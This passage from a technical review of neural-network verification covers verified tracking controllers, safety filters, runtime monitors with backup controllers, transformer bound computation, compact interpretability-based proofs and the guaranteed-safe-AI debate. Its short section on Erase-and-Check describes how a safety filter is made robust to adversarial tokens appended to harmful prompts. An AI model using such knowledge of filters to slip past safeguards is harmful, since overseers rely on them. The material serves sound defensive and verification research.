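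Two-level lattice networks are also much simpler to verify when the verifier uses their structure. Such a network computes several linear functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minima. The output exceeds a limit c only if all the functions in some group exceed c at the same input, and one linear program per group can rule this out. Kaulen and colleagues include these networks as a test for general verifiers, which have to treat them as ordinary ReLU networks with up to 67 million parameters.

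### Distilling a large controller

An engineer who already has a large controller can train a small one to reproduce its actions on many states, which is called distillation. Tian and colleagues point out that earlier methods of this kind, which turned networks into decision trees, don't guarantee that the copy is equivalent to the original. That matters only if the original stays in control, since a proof about the copy is enough if the copy replaces it.

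A proof about the copy can cover the original if their actions never differ by more than some δ, because the verifier can treat the difference as a disturbance. In the running example, the next state is then 0.5x plus an error of at most δ/2, and the state settles within ±δ. Proving that δ holds still requires bounding the large network over every relevant state, but only for a single evaluation instead of a whole loop.

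Distillation can also make the controller worse, as Lin and colleagues suspected of the network that imitated the lunar rover's planner.

### Proving the small part

Designers can also keep the large network if a small, verified component determines the final control action. Nath and colleagues do this for generative motion planners, networks with up to millions of parameters that produce a path from inputs such as images or text. Current tools cannot verify such a planner directly. Even for a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed reachable set grew without limit, although the actual trajectories stayed bounded.

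One method treats the planner's path as fixed and uses a small network to follow it. The network's inputs are the differences between the current state and the next few points on the path. For most systems, it had two hidden layers of eight neurons. The verifier combines all 100 time steps into one function and computes linear bounds that hold for every starting state in a box and every disturbance within stated limits. The path enters this function as a list of constants, so the planner's size does not affect verification.

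The proof took 101 seconds for a model car, about two minutes on average for a planar quadrotor, and 36 minutes for a quadrotor with twelve state variables. The next table gives the share of safe runs. Its first two planners guide a planar quadrotor, and the third guides a model car.

| Planner | Plans tested | Followed without feedback | With the tracking controller | After verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
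| Diffusion model | 126 | 78.5% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Flow matching | 108 | 68.5% | 81.5% | 100% |
| Vision-language model | 50 | not given | 16% | 100% |

The last column differs from the others because it counts only plans that passed the verifier. The method builds a library of these plans before operation. When the planner proposes a path, the machine follows the most similar path in the library. The proof assumes that the positions of the obstacles are known, and it can't show that the planner interpreted its instructions correctly.

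Nath and colleagues compare reachability analysis with testing on another planar quadrotor problem, where a million simulations produced only seven collisions. The computed reachable set overlapped the obstacle, which gave an immediate warning. They describe the overlap as certifying a possible violation, but only the seven simulated collisions prove that the quadrotor could hit the obstacle.

### Interventions that were not needed

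Conservativeness now limits which plans the machine can follow. The method discards a plan if its computed set touches an obstacle, even if the true set would not. If a proposed plan is safe but not in the library, the machine follows a different one.

A larger library reduces the second problem. If a random plan has probability p of being close enough to the proposed one, then ln(1/α)/p samples are enough to find a match with probability at least 1 − α. For p = 5 percent and α = 5 percent, that is 60 samples. Verifying each one takes 36 minutes for the larger quadrotor, so verifying them one after another would take a day and a half. The formula assumes that the plant has no disturbances and that all plans close to the proposed one would pass the verifier.

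A safety filter corrects single actions instead of whole plans. It usually relies on a barrier function h. If the network's command would violate the barrier condition, the filter replaces that command with the nearest one that satisfies the condition. The verifier only has to show that some command satisfies the condition in every state where h is zero or positive. Li and colleagues note that if the command enters the plant's equations linearly, checking the extreme commands is enough. The proof doesn't involve the network, so it remains valid after retraining.

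The cruise-control barrier h = 2Bp − v² shows how a filter can be too cautious. With the values used earlier, B = 5 m/s², v = 10 m/s and α = 0.1 per second, the filter requires braking of at least 4.5 m/s² at a gap of 20 m. But steady braking at 3.5 m/s² would end the approach within 14.3 m. If the network outputs 3.5 m/s², the filter overrides a safe command and the passengers feel a harder stop. Raising α to 0.5 lowers the required braking to 2.5 m/s², but steady braking at that rate would use the entire gap and leave no margin for delays. Uncertainty in the environment instead makes the filter intervene earlier, because the command must satisfy the condition for the worst disturbance in the uncertainty set.

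A filter also needs a valid proof. Nath and colleagues tested a filter with a learned barrier function on a model car, and only 46.4 percent of 1,000 runs stayed safe. They explain that training typically enforces the barrier condition only at sampled states.

A backup controller can replace the barrier function. Suppose the running example, with disturbances of up to 0.1, serves as the backup for a large network that nobody can verify. Linear bounds prove that the backup keeps the state in [−1, 1]. A monitor can then accept any action u from the large network for which x + 0.5u lies within ±0.9, since the next state will be in [−1, 1], where the backup is safe. Otherwise the backup acts. If looser bounds had proved the backup safe only on [−0.5, 0.5], the monitor would have to reject any action that puts x + 0.5u outside ±0.4, including many harmless ones.

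## What changes with large models

Proofs that cover a whole closed loop involve controllers with at most about a thousand neurons. Many current AI systems run on networks with billions of parameters (weights and biases). Verifiers can't yet handle such a network as a whole, partly because of its size.

### How the sizes compare

The table compares two controllers from ARCH-COMP 2026 with networks from VNN-COMP 2025 and the language models in Ladner and Althoff (2026), *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. The controllers' parameter counts are calculated from the layer sizes that Sasaki and colleagues give.

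| Network | Parameters | Uncertain inputs | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 9,300 | 6 | 50 decisions in a loop |
| Spacecraft docking controller | 68,000 | 4 | 40 decisions in a loop |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | one evaluation |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | one evaluation |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | one evaluation |
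| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | one evaluation |
| Small open language models | 0.1–2.6 billion | several per word | single layers |

The docking controller and the vision transformers are about the same size, and both are hard to verify. The docking controller is hard because it acts 40 times in a row, even though it has few uncertain inputs, and no tool has proved that it meets its full specification. The transformers run only once, but every value in the image may change, and the best tool of 2025 left 75 of 200 claims undecided.

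VGG-16 is 2,000 times larger, but some claims about it are much simpler. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the perturbations range from a single pixel to the whole image. Each neuron in the first layer takes input from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, and the layer applies 64 filters at every position. Changing one pixel therefore affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons, and the rest keep a fixed value. About three quarters of the parameters are in one later layer with only 4,096 neurons, where the extra weights make each neuron's sum longer but leave its ReLU with the same two cases.

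The parameter count mainly determines how long one bound computation takes and how much memory it needs. The number of bound computations a proof requires depends more on the input set and on how many neurons are unstable.

For a language model, even the input set is hard to define. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector, with 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2. Ladner and Althoff consider sentences in which synonyms replace some words. If each of ten words has five synonyms, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, such sentences. They avoid listing these sentences by enclosing the vectors for each word and its synonyms in the smallest convex set that contains them. The combined set for all ten words has at most 50 dimensions. But it also contains points between the word vectors that correspond to no text, so the analysis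 is already conservative before the first layer.

### Products of two uncertain quantities

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass information between tokens through a step called attention. The network computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query and another's key gives a score for how much the first token should draw on the second. The network turns these scores into weights and computes a weighted average of the values.

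In a ReLU network, every multiplication has one fixed factor, the weight. In attention, both factors depend on the input. If a query entry q and a key entry k each lie between −1 and 1, two planes bound their product from below:

qk ≥ −1 − q − k and qk ≥ −1 + q + k.

Neither plane is better everywhere, and a fast verifier propagates only one. Suppose q and k both equal x, so their product is x² and never negative. The first plane gives a lower bound of −1 − 2x, which falls to −3 at x = 1. This is worse than the bound of −1 from plain interval arithmetic. Averaging the two planes also gives −1, and no other weighted average does better.

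An established method from 2020 always uses the first of two lower-bounding planes, L₁ and L₂. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows how to choose a better plane. The larger of the two equals L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁), so a verifier can replace the ReLU with its usual lower line, which has an adjustable slope between 0 and 1. The slope determines the mix of L₁ and L₂, and gradient steps can optimise it, as in α-CROWN.

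The new method was compared with the old one on ten text classifiers that judge whether a review is positive, with 140 claims for each. Each claim lets the vector of one word move within a certain radius. With one layer, the two methods proved about the same radii. In the best cases, the new method proved radii 3.6 times as large with six layers, and about 2.7 times as large for TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. The gain probably increases with depth because each layer starts from tighter bounds.

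### Softmax, normalisation and depth

The function that turns scores into weights is softmax. For scores s₁ to s_K, the weight of token j is

e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)).

Each softmax weight depends on all the scores, so bounding the weights separately allows combinations that don't add up to 1. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) instead computes the exact minimum of the weighted average when each score has its own range.

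Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 5, and each exponential can lie anywhere from 1 to 2. Raising a token's score lowers the average if its value is below the average, and raises the average if its value is above it. At the minimum, the tokens with the smallest values therefore have the highest scores and the others have the lowest. This leaves four candidates:

- no score high: (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2,
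- the first score high: (0 + 1 + 5)/4 = 1.5,
- the first two high: (0 + 2 + 5)/5 = 1.4,
- all three high: (0 + 2 + 10)/6 = 2.

The exact minimum is 1.4. For 128 tokens, the method checks 129 candidates instead of 2¹²⁸ combinations.

The improvement was large on the easy task of distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones. For small attention networks and pixel changes of up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified images with a proof rose from 20.3 to 77.8 percent. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also tested a full transformer block, in which further layers follow the attention step, on pictures of clothing. The network classified 70.8 percent correctly, and the share with a proof rose from 5.6 to 14 percent for pixel changes of up to 0.02.

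Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no method can do better using only a separate range for each score. The remaining excess comes from what these ranges omit. The scores all depend on the same input, so they usually can't all take their worst values at once, and the values being averaged depend on that input too. Interval arithmetic loses the same kind of information in the running example, where it doesn't track which action goes with which state.

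Transformers also normalise each token's vector by dividing it by the standard deviation of its entries. If a verifier can only bound this deviation between 0.1 and 1, it must allow for the vector growing up to tenfold. Researchers often avoid the problem by changing the network. Liu and colleagues leave out the division, and the vision transformers in VNN-COMP use batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear function after training. Kaulen and colleagues report that the benchmark's designers also reduced these transformers to two or three layers because they are difficult to verify. Proofs about these modified networks don't apply to the standard versions.

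The deepest classifier that Liu and colleagues tested has six layers, while the smallest GPT-2 has twelve. Each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's, so the excess in the bounds accumulates from layer to layer, much as it does over the steps of a closed loop.

### Writing one token after another

A language model that writes text, or a robot policy that outputs its actions as tokens, is a kind of closed loop because it chooses a token, adds it to its input and runs again. If the bounds don't determine which token scores highest, the verifier must follow every token that could, just as it must follow every possible advisory in the aircraft problem VerticalCAS. With two such tokens at each step, an output of 100 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁰.

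A good controller can counteract this growth by steering different states towards the same target, which shrinks earlier differences. Text generation has no built-in tendency to do this. Earlier tokens stay in the input, and one different word near the beginning can change everything that follows. Models also often sample tokens at random. A worst-case proof must then cover every token with a positive probability, unless the system excludes the unlikely ones.

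### What proofs about language models cover today

To understand a language model, researchers often train a replacement network that imitates one part of it with a small number of active features, each with a readable label such as "pathogen". Ladner and Althoff prove a limit on how far the replacement's output can differ from that part's output for every point in a set, which is a narrower result than verifying the model's behaviour.

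For GPT-2, both the proven limit and the largest difference found by searching for bad inputs are larger in later layers, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase. Using set-based training, as is done for controllers, on a replacement for layer 6 reduced the proven limit by about 90 percent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the wording changed.

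These proofs start at the layer in question. Verifiers can't propagate a set through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff build each layer's set from the vectors that altered sentences produce at that layer. The guarantee doesn't cover sentences whose vectors fall outside this set.

Many robustness claims are false, so better bounds could not prove them. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21 percent of cases. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing.

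Other guarantees for large language models avoid analysing the network. Rezazadeh and Davoodi mention Erase-and-Check, a wrapper around a safety filter. In its simplest form, it removes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs the filter on every version. If the filter recognises a harmful request, Erase-and-Check also catches that request when misleading tokens are added at the end, up to the same limit, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. The guarantee holds for a model of any size, but it covers only harmful requests that the filter already recognises.

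### Shorter proofs through understanding

General verifiers use only a network's weights and activation functions. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether knowing how a network works makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They made claims about average accuracy over all possible inputs, so a proof can leave some inputs uncovered if it counts them as errors.

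The networks had learned a simple method. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and the network copies the number that gets the most.

Testing all 64⁴ inputs (about 17 million) gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes an average. To show that the network correctly finds the maximum of 5, 9, 40, 12, we only need to check simpler sequences with the same maximum and last number, such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. Even shorter proofs group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them.

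| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without regrouping terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first step reduced the work by a factor of 4 million and lost less than five percentage points. The next reduced it by only another factor of 16 and lost another 25 points. Such savings would matter more with a real model's vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences, while a proof whose length grows with the square of the vocabulary size would have about 2.5 billion cases.

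The last two rows differ in how they handle a quantity that appears twice. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of −y + (y + z), where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −1 and 1. Minimising the two terms separately gives −10 − 1 = −11. Moving y from the second term to the first cancels it and gives the true minimum, −1. Gross and colleagues could regroup terms this way because they knew from studying the networks which parts varied with which inputs.

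They also found that proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds when the simplified description matched the network more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses such proofs to test explanations, on the basis that a good explanation allows a tighter bound, a shorter proof or both.

The main obstacle was small errors with no recognisable pattern. One matrix in the attention calculation is a product of several others, and a single pattern, more attention for larger numbers, accounts for nearly all of it. Simplifying the whole product causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each factor separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice. One remedy they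 suggest is to replace worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour, but that would give up soundness.

Later work has extended the approach to transformers trained on modular addition and related algebraic tasks. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), more detailed explanations again led to better bounds, but researchers still wrote the proofs by hand, which is the main bottleneck for larger models. These tasks all have exact answers and a structure mathematicians already understood, so the results are weak evidence about networks trained on ordinary text.

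### The argument over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proofs, meant to cover general AI systems as well as controllers. Their framework has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that provides an auditable proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model. In control, these correspond to the plant with its uncertainty set, the safety specification and the verifier.

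If a small verified controller carries out the plans of a network with billions of parameters, the proof doesn't have to analyse the network itself. Nath and colleagues used this approach for motion planners. The verifier is therefore not necessarily the hardest part, so critics of the broader proposal concentrate on the specification and the world model.

A safe following distance is easy to write as a formula. Manganaris and colleagues give another example that logic handles well, in which a robot must keep visiting two offices, never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once. But they also describe growing interest in household and medical assistants with open-ended goals, and nobody has a formula for "do no harm" in a patient's home. Even the much narrower requirement that a model treat sentences with the same meaning alike has no exact definition,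 so Ladner and Althoff had to approximate it with a dictionary of synonyms and with paraphrases from another language model.

World models have a similar problem. A car's motion follows known equations, but simulating its camera images requires a trained generator whose accuracy nobody can prove. Predicting how people would respond to an AI system's advice is harder still. A set of possible responses, like a set of disturbances, can be too wide or too narrow.

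Supporters of formal verification can reply that every safety argument depends on a specification and a model of the environment, and that a formal argument at least makes its assumptions visible. Testing also assumes that the test cases resemble later use. The environment model may include wide uncertainty, and monitors can check its assumptions during operation and switch to a backup if the assumptions fail. Proofs could also begin with narrow tasks that have clear requirements.

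These replies are convincing for a vehicle or a power grid, where engineers already have equations, measurable limits and often a safe fallback. They are much less convincing for a general assistant, because someone must specify what the monitor measures and the backup needs a state known to be safe. The published evidence also covers far less than the full proposal. In 2026, Ladner and Althoff still describe verifying an entire language model as a future goal.

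### What AI provers can and cannot shorten

AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer checks, which could remove the bottleneck of writing compact proofs by hand. AI could also propose Lyapunov functions, cutting planes and better places to split, or help to write better verifiers, as a coding agent did for Vibecheck. A bad suggestion doesn't make the verification unsound as long as a reliable checker examines the result.

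Gross and colleagues divide a proof into a general argument and a record of the calculation that applies the argument to a network's weights. The record is usually far longer. AI can write the argument sooner, but the calculation gets shorter only if the new argument needs fewer steps. For example, a checker that follows the argument of the lidar quadrotor's Lyapunov proof must still check the bound on every final piece.

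Under fixed proof rules, each true claim has a shortest proof, which no prover can shorten. If NP differs from coNP, some safe networks have no short proof of safety under any rules that a computer can check efficiently. But current proofs may be far longer than necessary. For the twelve copies of the running example, twelve equations replaced 4,096 boxes. An AI prover that finds similar structure in a trained controller could save a great deal of computation. It could also help design another controller that does the same job with a shorter proof.

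A proof checker can't check whether a formal claim expresses what its author meant. A machine-checked proof of the miscoded stability condition for the vertical take-off aircraft would have been valid but still left almost half the box uncovered.
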